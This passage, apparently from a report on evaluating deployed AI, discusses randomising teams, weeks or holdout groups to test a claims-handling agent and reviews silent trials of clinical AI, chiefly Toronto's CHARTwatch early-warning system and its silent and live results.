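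If claims compete for stock or for staff who handle escalations, the trial has to randomise whole teams or regions, each with its own warehouse and queue. Hospitals do this with wards. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls random assignment of wards or hospitals the gold standard for testing clinical decision support systems. NEJM Journal Watch summarises such a trial, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, of an algorithm that uses nurses' notes to warn of a patient's decline. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent in units with the warnings and 0.95 percent in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

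Assigning teams requires far more data. The same factor applies, with *m* now the number of claims per team. If the correlation within a team is only 0.01, detecting the fall from 90 to 87 percent takes 27 teams per group with 200 claims each, or 20 with 1,000 claims each. Adding more claims can't reduce this below 18 teams per group, or 36 in total, and few companies have that many separate claims teams.

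A company with a single team can randomly assign periods instead, for example by having the agent handle all claims in some weeks and the workers handle all claims in others. Every claim in a week is then handled with the stock and queues that one policy produced. With 1,000 claims a week and the same correlation, the trial would last 40 weeks. Effects also carry over from one week to the next. If the agent empties the warehouse on Sunday, the workers start Monday without stock, so the company may have to discard data from the first days of each period. Periods do not work if they are shorter than the time an effect takes to appear. If news of easy refunds takes a month to spread, it would affect claims in both agent weeks and worker weeks.

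For slow effects, the company can keep a comparison group after the launch, for example by leaving a random 5 percent of customers with workers for a year. Choi and colleagues could link late payments over the following 12 months to the AI callers only because the lender had assigned borrowers at random and tracked both groups. Five percent of 50,000 claims a year is 2,500, enough to measure the difference in success rate to within about 1.2 points, or 1.5 allowing for the repeat customers above. The company has to keep enough trained workers for this group. If customers in the group hear about easy refunds from their neighbours, they will send more claims too, and the comparison will understate the effect.

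### Silent trials in medicine

Medicine has the most developed practice of silent trials, which test AI without letting it act. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance for these trials. They write that silent trials can test local performance, data security, whether the system is practical to operate, the thresholds for each risk category and the fit with existing work. They consider silent trials underused for assessing local fairness and involving patients.

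In practice, silent trials fall short of this list. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced Tikhomirov and colleagues' review of silent trials, reports that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others published only minimal results, without describing how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording missing data, delays and how often the model is run on a kind of patient it was not built for. It leaves over-reliance on the system and doctors' overrides to later studies in which doctors see the output, and leaves the effect on patients to a randomised trial.

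*Clinical AI Beyond Development* searched for studies of clinical AI after the development stage and included only 18. It calls silent trials a "bridge" between development and use, and finds that direct evidence from live systems is limited and weighted towards radiology. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, which found that researchers had evaluated three of them for clinical effectiveness.

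CHARTwatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has both silent and live results. Every hour it reads the laboratory results and vital signs of patients on the general medicine ward and flags those likely to die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent period that began in November 2019. The hospital planned for four months and added six when the pandemic arrived. During the silent period, the team found that the connections to the databases for medication and nurses' notes were unreliable, and dropped both sources. It also adjusted the software to a new version of a blood test. In August 2020 alerts went live for two of the seven medical teams, and the rest followed over six weeks.

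| Measure | Silent, January to May 2020 | Live, August 2020 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for death or intensive care at any time in the stay | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| AUC for death or intensive care within 48 hours | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Flagged patients who died or needed intensive care | 17% | 26% |
| Alerts followed by the required checks of vital signs | None to measure | 65% at first, 74% later |

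The silent run seems to have predicted live accuracy well in the first row and to have been too pessimistic in the next two. Both comparisons are confounded, because the silent months included the first wave of the pandemic and live alerts can change the outcomes that the model predicts. Poursoltan and colleagues explain that if doctors save flagged patients, the model's predictions look less accurate even though the system is working.

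The bottom row and the effect on deaths both depend on staff, so they could appear only once staff received alerts. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that 1.6 percent of 4,023 patients died unexpectedly with the system live, compared with 2.1 percent of 9,626 before, and puts the reduction at 26 percent. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), who carried out the study, describe it as controlled but not randomised. The comparison patients were in other hospital units that did not use the system.

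An earlier study shows why a comparison group matters. According to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, Winslow and colleagues ran a similar warning system silently for ten months and then live for ten. Deaths fell significantly among the patients it flagged, but they also fell among those it did not flag. Staff training, new routines or attention to the project may have helped both groups. A company that uses its shadow period as the baseline for its live period risks crediting its agent with improvements that had another cause, such as better deliveries by the courier.

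Clinicians decide what to do after every CHARTwatch alert, so even its live results come from the stage where a human approves each action. Some systems, such as programs that phone patients, act before anyone reviews what they do. For these, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring whether the systems pass the right cases to staff, how much follow-up work they leave and what happens to the patients.
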